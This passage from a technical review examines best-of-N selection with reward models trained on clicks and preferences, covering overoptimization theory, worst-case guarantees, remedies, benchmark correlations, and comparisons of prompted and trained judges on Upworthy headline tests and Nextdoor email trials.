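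Another cause is rare candidates unlike the training data. The reward model has little basis for scoring them, so its errors are likely to be larger, and best-of-N favors texts with large upward errors. For instance, suppose 90% of candidates are ordinary texts with a true value of 1 and a scoring error with a standard deviation of 1. The other 10% are strange texts with a true value of 0 and a standard deviation of 3. Strange texts make up about 12% of the winners with five candidates but nearly 60% with sixty-four, even though the errors are normal and average zero for both kinds. Gui and colleagues prove more generally that if normal errors are largest for texts of low true value, best-of-N can do worse than choosing at random.

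The third cause is heavy-tailed error, where extreme errors are much more common than under a bell curve. A very high score can come from an excellent text or an enormous error, and with heavy tails the error is the more likely explanation. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyzes what happens as a system raises the score a text needs to be accepted. It assumes that the score is the sum of true value and an independent error. If the error has heavy tails and true value has sufficiently lighter ones, the average true value of the accepted texts returns to that of the generator's ordinary output. If the error's tails are lighter than any exponential and true value has no upper limit, this average grows without limit.

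Gui and colleagues obtain a similar result for best-of-N when true value has an upper limit, as a click rate does. They also assume that errors are independent of true value. With normal errors, the true value of the selected text approaches that limit as the number of candidates grows. With Laplace errors, whose tails fall off exponentially, the gain levels off. With heavier tails, the gain eventually disappears, though this can take a very large number of candidates. In their simulations with up to 512 candidates, the heaviest-tailed errors produced a clear decline, but errors with only slightly heavy tails did not.

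Kwa and colleagues found the scores of two open-source reward models consistent with light tails, but they warn that real errors probably aren't independent of true value. They note that a bounded reward function prevents the problem in training, but squeezing the scores into a fixed range doesn't change which text best-of-N selects, because the order of the scores stays the same.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, argue that true value can have at most one turning point as N grows. It can improve throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or decline from the start. They state this for any bounded, non-negative true value, which is too broad. If Q(u) = u − u¹⁰ + u¹⁰⁰/2, for example, the formula above gives an expected value of 0.41 with one candidate, 0.53 with three and 0.31 with sixty, after which it climbs back toward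 0.50. Gui and colleagues prove that V(N) has no more turning points than Q, so the claim does hold when Q has at most one. It is still reasonable to expect a single peak when a reward model is informative in general but unreliable among its highest scores.

### Worst-case guarantees

A company rarely knows the shape of Q, so other researchers have asked how badly best-of-N can do given only an average error. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, assume that true value lies between 0 and a maximum R, and that the reward model's mean squared error on the generator's ordinary texts is ε². They compare best-of-N with an ideal writer. A coverage number C measures how far the ideal writer's texts are from what the generator tends to write, and is larger when the generator seldom writes them. If N is large enough relative to C, the shortfall in true value is at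 most a constant times

R·C·log(R/ε)/N + √(N·ε²)

The first term falls as N grows, because the generator has more chances to write something good. The second term grows because best-of-N can make a text up to N times as common, so the mean squared error on the selected texts can be up to N times as large as on ordinary ones. Huang and colleagues prove that this growth does occur in some cases, where the reward model is badly wrong about rare texts. They also show that in some cases no choice of N achieves the best possible guarantee. Best-of-N with a well-chosen N does match that guarantee, up to a logarithmic factor, under the stricter assumption that the ideal writer is at most a fixed number of times as likely as the generator to write any given text.

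Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach a more favorable conclusion using different measures. They measure success by how often the chosen text beats a fresh draw, and error by how often the reward model misorders two of the generator's own texts. On these measures, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. Their guarantee also has an error term that grows with N, roughly N times the pairwise error rate.

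These guarantees are of little practical use for reward models trained on clicks. With a pairwise error rate of 33% and five candidates, the error term is about 1.7, but two win rates can't differ by more than 1, so the guarantee doesn't even rule out a selected text that is worse than a random one. That outcome isn't necessarily likely, and the normal model predicts a sizeable gain from the same accuracy. It assumes that errors are spread evenly over all texts, while the worst case assumes that they are concentrated in the texts most likely to be selected.

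### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to limit N. A softer selection rule, called soft best-of-N, picks a candidate at random with probabilities proportional to exp(λ × score). Statistical rejection sampling uses the same weighting, with 1/β in place of λ. A larger λ brings the rule closer to ordinary best-of-N. Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune method calculates the N at which true value peaks, or the best setting for soft best-of-N, but it needs a sample of texts with both predicted scores and true values. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) derives a guarantee for ordinary best-of-N that weakens as the reward model's largest error grows, and finds in an experiment that soft best-of-N can reduce overoptimization when the reward model is weak.

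Sriraman and Block suggest drawing at random from the top fraction of candidates. With twenty candidates, for example, the system could pick any of the top four. No text would then appear more than about five times as often as it would without selection, even if the company generates more candidates, as long as it still draws from the top fifth. With a perfect reward model, the random pick would do modestly worse than best-of-20, beating a fresh draw 88% of the time instead of 95%.

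Huang and colleagues propose a more elaborate rule, InferenceTimePessimism, which discards candidates below a score threshold and picks among the rest with probabilities proportional to how far their scores exceed it. This also caps how much more common any text can become, and the worst-case guarantee no longer deteriorates as N grows. To get the best guarantee, however, a company has to set the rule's strength using ε and C, which it usually doesn't know. Sriraman and Block prove that this rule can do much worse than their own when the goal is to win comparisons.

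*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) presents a method that adjusts caution for each prompt, selecting more cautiously when many candidates' scores are bunched near the maximum. Hsu and colleagues call this bunching a heavy tail, which is different from the heavy-tailed errors that Kwa and colleagues study. The method needs no data on true values, but one can't tell from scores alone whether the top-scored texts are good. Gui and colleagues tried a simpler measure based only on the spread of the top scores, and it was worse than chance at predicting where a limit on N would help.

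They had better results with measures that use true outcomes. They examined 13 reward models on five kinds of task with checkable answers, with 32 candidates per prompt. In six of the 65 combinations, all of which involved writing code, the top eighth of candidates by score was worse than average. With one reward model, correctness was highest with two candidates and 5.9 percentage points lower with 32. With three others, any selection reduced correctness. In the six bad combinations, limiting the number of candidates, with the limit chosen on half of the data, raised correctness on the other half by 9 percentage points compared with best-of-32. Ordinary pairwise accuracy was almost as good as the measure based on the top scores at predicting where a limit would help.

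Clicks are noisier than checkable answers, and nobody has shown that the same pattern holds for them. A company could test this by showing randomly chosen candidates to a small share of its users and comparing the response at each score percentile. It could then estimate Q for its own generator and use Q to calculate the expected response for any number of candidates up to about the number it has sampled per slot.

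## Experiments with annotators and simulated preferences

Measuring the true value of every candidate takes a lot of live traffic. At a click rate of 3%, a company needs about 3,200 sends to estimate one subject line's rate with a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. Doing this for 32 lines takes over 100,000 sends, while an average Nextdoor post gets about 600. Researchers therefore often use paid annotators, or a second model that simulates the users, because these can judge every candidate for a prompt.

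*Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese-language reward models, shows the advantage of scoring every candidate answer in advance. A generator wrote 32 answers to each of 87 instructions, and annotators scored all 2,784. The researchers could then look up the score of whichever answer a reward model picked.

Unlike users skimming an inbox, annotators read carefully because it is their job, and they apply the researchers' definition of a good text. Simulated judges are even further removed from users, since they are usually trained on annotators' choices. These experiments can therefore test whether best-of-N finds texts that a judge prefers, but not whether users would respond to those texts.

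### Summaries and web answers

Stiennon and colleagues ran one of the first large tests of best-of-N with a learned reward model. Their 1.3-billion-parameter generator wrote up to 2,048 summaries of a Reddit post, and annotators judged the ones that different reward models selected. They also selected summaries by ROUGE, a standard formula that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. As the number of candidates grew, annotators' preference for the ROUGE selections peaked sooner and much lower than their preference for the reward-model selections.

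ROUGE's accuracy on ordinary summaries did little to predict its accuracy on better ones. It agreed with annotators on about 57% of pairs from the original generator, but on only about 50% of pairs from a better generator trained on human feedback, which is no better than guessing. The reward models still agreed with annotators on 62% of the pairs from the better generator.

The researchers also trained generators against an earlier reward model. Light training improved the summaries, but heavier training made them worse, until the reward model tended to give higher scores to summaries the annotators liked less. When best-of-N and training reached the same average score, annotators found the summaries about equally good. One heavily trained generator had a KL divergence of 250 from the original, whereas best-of-2,048 can't exceed 6.6, which is probably part of the reason best-of-N avoided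 the worst results.

The final reward models also had the advantage of training on summaries that earlier reward models had picked, in some cases from 512 candidates, so annotators had already corrected some of the mistakes that lead to bad selections. A company that trains only on logs from before it used best-of-N has no such examples. The final models still had some faults. When people improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model preferred the improved version 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for human judges.

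Nakano and colleagues trained the reward model for their web-browsing system on about 16,000 comparisons. Annotators preferred the answer that the reward model ranked highest out of 64 to a single answer from the same generator 68% of the time, with ties counting as half. Training the generator against the reward model achieved only 58%, and combining the two methods was little better than selection alone. With a perfect reward model and perfectly consistent annotators, the selected answer would win 98% of comparisons. Reward-model errors, ties and disagreement among annotators all contribute to the shortfall, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

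Annotators also preferred the selected answers to those written by people using the same browser (56%) and to the top-voted answers on Reddit (69%). For the Reddit comparison, the researchers worried that their detailed criteria might not match what ordinary readers want, so they removed the citations and hired new annotators, who received only minimal instructions.

The number of candidates worth generating increased with the generator's size. For a given amount of computation, good combinations were 4 candidates from a model with 760 million parameters, 16 from one with 13 billion and 64 from one with 175 billion. The researchers found these combinations without paying for thousands of judgements by scoring the answers with a second reward model, trained on separate comparisons. Its scores predicted annotators' preferences well for best-of-N.

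### A larger model as the judge

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by three OpenAI researchers, replaced the annotators with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which labeled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers used 90,000 of these pairs to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Each small model then picked among answers from a generator with 1.2 billion parameters, and the gold model scored the answers picked.

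The winners' gold scores rose with the number of candidates, peaked and then fell. The researchers described the gain over a single answer with the formula

gain = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence. The constant α sets how fast the gain rises at first, and β sets how soon it turns down. They chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 candidates, then checked it against a run with up to 60,000, where it held up well.

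Under the formula, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β). If the peak comes at 1,000 candidates, five candidates achieve 60% of the maximum gain, sixteen achieve 80%, and 60,000 still achieve 91%. With a weaker reward model, for which the peak comes at sixteen candidates, using 1,000 leaves only 37% of the maximum gain.

Larger reward models selected better texts, but only when trained on enough data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Training on four times as much data helped, but repeating the same data four times didn't. A generator with 6 billion parameters gained less from selection than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

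The main weakness of this design is that the judge and the reward models may share mistakes, since all of them were built on GPT-3. If both overrate long answers, for example, the experiment counts those answers as successes, and the real peak comes earlier than the measured one. The researchers acknowledge this possibility and point out that their experiment leaves out any gap between what annotators choose and what people want.

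Later work has broadly confirmed earlier findings and added detail about data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They tested these reward models on 128 new prompts with 8,192 candidates each. For each reward model, they found the number of candidates that gave the highest gold score, and compared these peaks.

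The peak gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Under that formula, going from 6,000 to 60,000 comparisons adds slightly less than going from 600 to 6,000. The evidence for slow growth is strong, but the exact formula is less certain. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm explained 99.0% of the variation in the peaks, and its square root explained 99.2%. One smooth curve fitted the whole range, which makes a threshold at 2,000 comparisons, like the one in the OpenAI experiment, unlikely here. Newer base models may need less data before gains appear.

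Aouad and colleagues also added random errors, which changed a third of the labels in their largest dataset. The peak gain still grew in much the same way, which is encouraging for training on clicks. But the errors were random, and user feedback also contains biases, such as the tendency to react to goodbyes. The researchers also located each peak using gold scores, which a company doesn't have, and they leave tests with human preferences to future work.

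### Reranking BlenderBot's replies

Pang and colleagues came closer to commercial practice by taking their labels from ordinary users. They took 3.1 million replies that BlenderBot, Meta's public chatbot, sent between August 2022 and January 2023, and labeled each by what the user did next. The simplest label was whether the user replied. Others required the user's next message to have at least 5 or 20 words, or to combine a minimum length with a positive or joyful tone. They trained a separate pointwise reward model to predict each label.

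The researchers also tried to predict how many more messages the user would send and how many words those messages would contain in total. Accuracy stayed below 60% however they defined the labels, so they dropped both signals. A single reply may have too little influence on the rest of a conversation for such a label to be predictable.

For each test conversation, five crowdworkers compared the reply selected from 20 candidates with BlenderBot's ordinary reply, and the majority decided. In the table, the lead is the percentage of comparisons that the selected reply won minus the percentage it lost. GPT-3.5 identified the controversial, unfriendly and information-seeking replies, and agreed with the researchers more than 90% of the time.

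| Signal used for selection | Lead (points) | Controversial | Unfriendly | Seeks information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary replies) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% | 32.5% |
| User replied | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% | 47.5% |
| At least 5 words | +5.0 | 19.0% | 9.5% | 56.0% |
| At least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% | 46.0% |
| Not negative, at least 5 words | +8.5 | 13.0% | 6.0% | 60.0% |
| Positive, at least 5 words | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% | 41.0% |
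| Joyful, at least 5 words | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% | 49.0% |

Only the leads for messages of at least 20 words and for joyful messages were significant at the 5% level. Even these may be slightly too high, because the researchers judged 100 conversations for every signal, then another 100 only for the more promising ones. The drop in controversial replies under the joy signal is about two and a half standard errors, so it is probably real. The rise in unfriendly replies, from 9.0% to 12.5%, is only about one standard error and could easily be due to chance.

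Every signal led to more replies that sought information, presumably because people tend to answer questions. Pang and colleagues found that some signals also led to more off-topic questions, which may prolong a conversation without improving it.

Selection raised the average predicted score for every signal, but annotators' preferences didn't rise correspondingly. The model trained on whether users replied already gave ordinary replies an average score of 0.957. Selection raised this to 0.999, but annotators liked the results no better. For the signal based on messages of at least 20 words, the average rose from 0.332 to 0.708, and annotators preferred its selections by the largest margin. One explanation is that almost any reply gets some answer, so the first signal hardly distinguishes between candidates. The 20-word signal was also easier to predict, with 76% accuracy on a balanced test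 set compared with 68% for the first.

Part of the benefit may not come from user feedback. As a control, the researchers picked the candidate to which the generator gave the highest probability, and this beat ordinary replies by 3 points. In a direct comparison with the control, the 20-word signal won 37.0% of the time and lost 29.5%, while the joy signal won 33.0% and lost 29.0%. With 200 conversations, the standard error of these leads would be nearly 6 points. The study therefore provides only weak evidence that training on user feedback works better than a selection rule that doesn't use it.

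The instructions also shaped the results. Annotators were asked to favor sensible, engaging and friendly replies, so they had reason to mark down a provocative reply even if a real user would have answered it.

Pang and colleagues first hoped to use GPT-3.5 for the preference judgements too, but it matched their own judgements on only 64.5% of comparisons, against 86% for the crowdworkers. Its judgements averaged over many conversations mostly agreed with the crowdworkers' about which signals helped, but exaggerated some leads. For the signal based on messages that weren't negative, the lead was 19 points with GPT-3.5 and 8.5 with the crowdworkers.

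### Benchmark accuracy and best-of-N results

Running best-of-N and judging the winners is expensive, so developers often choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of texts with known labels. *RM-Bench* (2024) found that reward models with higher benchmark scores also gave larger best-of-N gains on coding and mathematics. The largest test of this relationship is *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025). For most of its 1,865 prompts, the reward model must pick the one correct answer among four, so guessing scores 25%.

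Each of 113 reward models was run on the benchmark, then used to pick from 16 candidates on seven other sets of tasks, including mathematics, coding and factual questions. The correlation between a model's average benchmark score and its average best-of-16 result was 0.87.

This figure is less useful for choosing between good models than it looks. The 113 models ranged widely in quality, which raises the correlation. Among models whose benchmark scores are spread a quarter as widely, the correlation would be about 0.4 if the underlying relationship stayed the same. Most of the tasks also had answers that a program could check, which is not true of judging a subject line's appeal.

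Benchmark scores were a poorer guide to training generators than to selecting texts. Malik and colleagues trained generators against 17 of the reward models. Reward models similar to the generator gave about equally good results across benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5, while some high-scoring models built on a different base model gave much worse results. *R-Align* (2026) reports correlations of only 0.22 to 0.38 between accuracy on three benchmarks and the quality of the trained generators. Developers can therefore trust a benchmark more if they only want to select texts than if they plan to train on the reward model's scores.

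The source of the benchmark's labels also matters. In the tests for *Cheems*, which covered 26 reward models and best-of-32 selection, a benchmark labeled by people predicted the results better than versions labeled by GPT-4o. The measure of success can also be a weak point. *PRMB* (2026), a benchmark for counseling conversations, judges the winning replies by BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity to a reference text, which the paper acknowledges doesn't fully capture whether a reply is therapeutically appropriate.

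Accuracy on pairs also overstates how well a judge can choose from a larger group. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested language models as judges of research agents' work. The judges were less accurate at picking the one sound piece of work when it appeared with four to seven flawed alternatives than when it appeared with only one. Some of this drop is expected, since a judge that is right on 80% of pairs would prefer the sound work to all of five alternatives only 33% of the time if its errors were independent. Best-of-N can still be worthwhile despite such errors, because the second-best candidate may be nearly as good as the best.

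Reward models do particularly poorly when people want different things. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested them on pairs of answers that were both of high general quality, but only one of which met the particular user's needs. The most accurate model reached 76% in its best subject area, and models trained specifically for personalization did worse. A reward model trained on pooled clicks has a similar limitation, because it learns what the average recipient responds to.

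In experiments on image captions, *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) found that higher accuracy on preference pairs does not necessarily lead to better best-of-N selection. When the researchers retrained their reward model on the generator's own outputs, with verified labels, it became better at picking captions even though its benchmark accuracy fell. The paper advises developers to test a reward model on samples from their own generator.

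## Prompted and trained models compared on past A/B tests

Companies that run A/B tests usually keep the results, so researchers can easily test a model against the behaviour of real users. They give the model the competing texts from a finished test, without the results, and check whether it picks the one that got more clicks. They can repeat this for every new model without showing the texts to more users.

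A replay of past A/B tests only covers texts that a company showed to users, so it has no outcome for a headline that a model prefers but nobody tested. People also wrote most of the texts in these archives, so a good result may not carry over to choosing among five similar candidates from one language model.

A company can prompt a model to write an engaging text or to judge which of several existing texts users will prefer. A better writing prompt improves the candidate texts and can be combined with any reward model. A prompted judge competes directly with the reward model, because either can choose the text in best-of-N sampling. Replaying past A/B tests can evaluate a prompted judge, but writing prompts need live trials.

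### The Upworthy headline archive

Upworthy, an American news site, tested several headlines for each article between January 2013 and April 2015 and assigned visitors to them at random. *LOLA* (Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng, 2024) used 17,681 of these tests, with 77,245 headlines, 277 million impressions and 3.7 million clicks. Each model had to pick the headline with the highest click rate in 3,263 held-out tests. Guessing would be right 33% of the time.

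Prompted models did little better than that. GPT-3.5 was right in 30% of tests and GPT-4 in 38%, or 40% when its prompt included two solved examples. Marking the wrong headline as the winner in those examples made no significant difference, so GPT-4 apparently learned the format of the task from them rather than what readers like.

Models trained on the click data did better than prompted ones. A linear regression on OpenAI's embeddings, lists of numbers representing a text's meaning, reached 46.3%. Meta's open 8-billion-parameter model Llama 3 reached 46.9% after fine-tuning, and a fine-tuned GPT-4o reached 48.8%. The embeddings for the whole archive cost $0.29, while prompting GPT-4 on the test set alone cost about $16. University students did no better than chance on an easier version of the task, picking the winner in 51.6% of pairs with clearly different click rates.

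These accuracies look low partly because the winner of many close tests is due to chance, as is also true of Nextdoor's labels. An average headline got about 48 clicks from 3,600 impressions, with a standard deviation of 7 clicks.

Guessing would succeed 33% of the time on this test set but only about 25% of the time across the whole Upworthy archive, where most tests had four or more headlines. The test set was easier because it averaged 3.7 headlines per test, against 4.4 in the archive. On five other random splits, the embedding model scored only 40 to 41%. If those splits had the usual number of headlines, the model's lead over guessing was about 15 points, slightly more than the 13 points in the main result.

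### Predictions as a starting point for an experiment

Ye and colleagues concluded that predictions couldn't replace experiments, and used them to start one instead. Their method, LOLA, builds on a standard algorithm that shifts traffic toward better headlines while a test is running. For each headline, the algorithm calculates an optimistic estimate of the click rate:

bound = estimated click rate + α√(log t / n)

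Here n is the number of times readers have seen this headline, t is the number of impressions for all headlines so far, and α, set to 0.08, controls how much the algorithm explores. The algorithm shows the next reader the headline with the highest bound. A headline that few people have seen has a large second term, so the algorithm can still choose it.

LOLA calculates a second bound that counts the fine-tuned model's prediction as if it came from 1,000 earlier impressions, and uses the lower of the two bounds. Suppose the model predicts a 2% click rate for a headline in a test of 2,000 impressions, but the headline gets only 5 clicks from its first 500. The real data give an estimate of 1% and a bound of 1.99%, while adding the imaginary impressions gives an estimate of 1.67% and a bound of 2.24%. LOLA uses 1.99%, so a prediction that is too high can't raise the bound above the one calculated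 from real clicks.

Ye and colleagues compared the methods in a simulation that generated clicks at each headline's recorded click rate. The simulated A/B test used 20% of the traffic for testing and then showed the winning headline to everyone else. The table gives the percentage gain in total clicks.

| Impressions per headline | LOLA over A/B test | LOLA over prediction alone | Prediction alone over A/B test |
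|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8.7% | 0.1% | 8.6% |
| 200 | 8.2% | 1.8% | 6.3% |
| 1,000 | 5.1% | 5.0% | 0.1% |

"Prediction alone" means showing everyone the headline with the highest predicted score, which is best-of-N with human-written candidates. With 50 impressions per headline, the A/B test shows each headline only ten times before choosing, and most headlines get no clicks. Its choice is nearly random, so the 8.6% gain is close to the gain from choosing by predicted score instead of at random. With 1,000 impressions per headline, the A/B test does about as well as prediction alone.

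Many products are in the low-traffic range. Nextdoor sends 600 emails per post, so testing five subject lines would give each only 120, and a chatbot's reply is shown only once.

### Newer models on the same archive

Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, repeated the comparison with current models. They trained on headlines from before October 2014 and tested on later ones. From each later experiment, they took the pair of headlines whose click rates differed most clearly and kept it if the difference was statistically significant, which left 2,892 pairs. Random guessing scores 50%. Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 are models from Anthropic, and Qwen3 is an open model family from Alibaba.

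| Judge | Pairs judged correctly |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, prompted | 53.7% |
| Sonnet 5.5, prompted | 62.8% |
| Sonnet 5.5, prompted with ten similar solved pairs | 71.2% |
| Opus 5.5, prompted | 72.1% |
| Simple classifier on embeddings, trained | 74.7% |
| Qwen3 0.6B, trained | 83.2% |
| Qwen3 8B, trained on shares of clicks | 86.5% |
| Qwen3 8B, trained on click counts | 87.4% |

Training on clicks raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from near chance to 87%, and a much smaller trained model beat every prompted one. More elaborate prompting helped only a little. On a subset of 600 pairs, Opus scored 70.2% with one judgement per pair and 73.7% with more reasoning and a majority vote of five judgements. Solved examples helped Sonnet more than they had helped GPT-4, probably because Jung and An picked examples that resembled each test pair.

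A company can get this advantage with less data than Upworthy's whole archive. The 8B model scored 77.8%, still ahead of Opus, when trained on a random quarter of the data, about 1,900 groups of competing headlines. With half of the data, it scored 84.5%.

The percentages would be lower in everyday use, where many candidates are about equally good. In the third of pairs with the smallest gaps in click rate, the small trained model scored 79.8% and Opus 67.3%, and even these gaps were statistically significant. When the 8B model had to choose among all of an article's headlines, 4.3 on average, it picked the recorded winner 47% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

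Whether the reward model read headlines one at a time or together made little difference. The version trained on click counts, which scores each headline separately, was 0.9 points ahead of the version trained on shares of clicks, which reads all of an article's headlines at once (95% interval −0.2 to 2.0). Both versions remove the effect of the article's own appeal. Training on plain wins and losses instead of click counts lowered performance by 1.9 points.

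The way a company trains its model can matter more. In *Comparative Analysis of Low-Rank Adaptation in Large Language Models*, Sirsat, Sethi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters to write the number of the winning headline. It was right in only 35.7% of 3,263 tests, apparently the same ones that Ye and colleagues used, while a regression on embeddings reached 42.8%. In about 2% of tests, it named an option that didn't exist. Jung and An's model of the same size did better, probably in large part because it learned from the clicks on every headline and produced a score.

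### What prompted judges get wrong

Upworthy's readers tended to avoid headlines with question marks. In Jung and An's test pairs, the correlation between having a question mark and winning was −0.17. It was +0.08 for the prompted 8B model and −0.07 for Opus. After training on clicks, the 8B model came close to the readers' figure.

The wording of the question also affected accuracy. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller Anthropic model, was right 61.4% of the time when asked which headline got the higher click rate, but only 51.1% when asked which one it would click as a reader. For Sonnet the figures were 68.0% and 65.5%. Asking the model for a prediction therefore seems safer than asking it to answer as a reader. Swapping the order of the headlines also changed Sonnet's answer in 28% of pairs.

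In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026), Spotify researchers Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren measured the question-mark error in clicks, using 417 Upworthy tests that compared a question with another kind of headline. The question lowered the click rate by 0.116 percentage points on average. GPT-4o mini estimated each headline's click rate ten times and predicted a drop of 0.045 points, or 39% of the real effect.

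They then used real click data to learn how the model's estimates relate to actual click rates. The two more flexible versions of this correction gave drops of 0.079 and 0.072 points. Persson and colleagues call the gap closed because the remaining difference is within sampling error, but the corrected estimates still show only about two thirds of the effect.

The correction works only if the model's estimate captures everything about the change in wording that affects clicks. A company can check this for kinds of text it has already tested, but not for a new kind, where a prediction would be most useful. A reward model trained on old headlines has the same problem with a new style of writing.

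Jung and An provide some evidence that small changes in style do little harm. When they removed every pair containing a question mark from the training data, their embedding classifier lost only 0.6 points on pairs with question marks, which is within the noise. When they removed headlines with digits, it lost 2.1 points. The age of the training data also mattered little. A classifier trained only on data from before late June 2013 lost 3.3 points on headlines from 2015, but one trained on an equally small sample of recent data also lost 1.9 points. The preferences of Upworthy's readers were evidently more stable than those of the annotators of Meta's chatbot, which became harder to predict within about a month.

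### Beyond headlines

The advantage of training is smaller or absent for some other kinds of behaviour. Jung and An asked models which of up to five articles a reader had clicked on Microsoft's news site. Given the reader's last ten clicks, prompted Sonnet was right 38.6% of the time and a trained 8B model 38.1%. For watch time on short videos, no text-only method did much better than chance.

The trained model was right about likes per view for 78% of 200 new short videos and prompted Sonnet for 58%, when both were given written descriptions of the frames. But a platform's recommendations influenced both the likes and the news clicks, so these results are weaker evidence about the text than a randomized test would be. Jung and An also cite a study of pairs of tweets from the same brand. In that study, GPT-4o with ten examples picked the tweet with more likes 60 to 62% of the time, and a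 trained model with 13 billion parameters did so 76 to 81% of the time.

Web pages were harder to judge. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026) reports a test by Squoosh, a company that sells automated reviews of web pages. Google's Gemini 3 Flash predicted the winners of 330 real A/B tests from screenshots. Cohen's kappa between its predictions and the results was 0.14, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A more expensive model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was no better.

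Accuracy alone would have hidden this failure, because the new version of the page had won 76% of the tests and a rule that always picks the new version would therefore score 76%. In addition, 44% of the recorded winners came from tests without a statistically significant result. On the tests with significant results, kappa was 0.11, and the 95% interval included zero.

The Squoosh team also tried counting only the cases where a panel of repeated judgements mostly agreed. This raised kappa to 0.31 on significant tests, but the team had compared several cut-offs on the same data. In a separate check on new tests, the 33 unanimous verdicts had a kappa of −0.10, though the sample was too small to be conclusive. An earlier run had reached the same verdict in all 31 overlapping cases, so consistent verdicts can still be wrong.

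Preferences between chatbot answers are difficult to predict from text alone. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026), paid crowdworkers asked their own questions and chose between answers from two language models, so the labels are stated preferences, not clicks. On 695 pairs, prompted Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched the worker's choice 53.0% of the time, and Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, did so 55.0% of the time. Reward models trained on the text also reached about 55%, which is unsurprising with so few examples.

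A small model that also used the worker's mouse and eye movements reached 64.2%, or 62.7% without the eye movements. People tend to spend longer on an answer they like. But these signals exist only after someone has read the answer, so they can't help a company choose which candidate to show, though they could supply training labels for a reward model that reads only text.

### Whether the gap has narrowed

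Prompted judges have improved since 2023, when Nextdoor's prompted GPT-3.5 was right on 42.5% of pairs, below the 50% expected from guessing. In the 2024 Upworthy study, GPT-4 beat guessing by 7 points, about half the fine-tuned Llama model's lead of 14. In Jung and An's study, Opus 5.5's lead over guessing was about 60% of the trained 8B model's. These fractions suggest that the gap has narrowed but is still large, though the tests differ too much to show a precise trend. The best prompted judges are now almost as accurate as a simple classifier on embeddings.

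Some of that improvement could come from leakage, where the answers were in the models' training data. The archive is public, and Upworthy's site published only the winning headlines, so a model trained on the site might have memorised them. Persson and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini the first four words of 300 headlines, and it never came close to reproducing the rest. Jung and An gave the 8B model the first half of 600 headlines. It completed one exactly, and it didn't recall winners more often than losers.

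Neither check rules out a vaguer familiarity with the winners, and Jung and An didn't run their check on Opus or Sonnet. Familiarity would raise the scores of prompted judges, so it can't explain why trained models beat them. But it could make the gap seem to have narrowed more since 2023 than it has. It might also help a trained model if fine-tuning brings out what the model had already absorbed about the archive.

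A company can largely avoid this problem by replaying its own tests from after the models' training data ended.

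## The Nextdoor trials of email subject lines

Testing a writing prompt requires live traffic. In 2023 Nextdoor tried both better prompts and a reward model on its email subject lines, and this is probably the most direct published comparison of the two.

The control group received emails with the post's opening words as the subject line. Nextdoor counted sessions, or visits to its service, since a subject line that draws more clicks should bring more visits. Zeng and colleagues report these changes relative to the control group:

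| How Nextdoor chose the subject line | Change in sessions |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT wrote an engaging line | −6.5% |
| ChatGPT extracted words from the post | −2.8% |
| A reward model chose between the extracted line and the opening words | +1% |

Telling ChatGPT to extract words instead of composing a line recovered 3.7 percentage points, and adding the reward model gained another 3.8. Prompt engineering alone never brought ChatGPT's lines level with the neighbors' own words. *Large Language Models for Social Networks* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up paper from the company, reports that prompt changes stopped helping after a few rounds, and that the version with the reward model raised weekly active users by 0.4% and advertising revenue by 1%. Neither paper gives error bars for these figures, which matters most for those closest to zero.

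### Prompting alone in notifications and invitations

Nextdoor's engineers also tried prompting without a reward model on push notifications, and it failed there too. The old notifications showed the user's own title and text, cut off with "...". In the first experiment, GPT-3.5 summarised both, and people opened the new notifications at 88% of the old rate. In the second, the engineers tried three prompts for the body text. Extracting text from the post reached 94% of the old rate, a first-person summary 93% and a question 86%. A third experiment, which also extracted the title from the post, gave 91%, 91% and 88% respectively. All the shortfalls were statistically significant.

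One post shows why a clearer subject line can do worse in this test. A parent wrote that their children had come home upset on Halloween. The old subject line broke off just after the parent asked them what had happened. GPT-3.5 wrote that someone had told the children they were too old to trick-or-treat, which left less reason to open the email. A user who learned all they wanted from the subject line and didn't open the email counts as a failure, although that subject line may have served them better.

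GPT-3.5 also invented things. It turned the title "Frisco/Prosper Scanner" into "Pond Discovery: Frisco". The engineers concluded that generated texts did better the closer they stayed to the original post.

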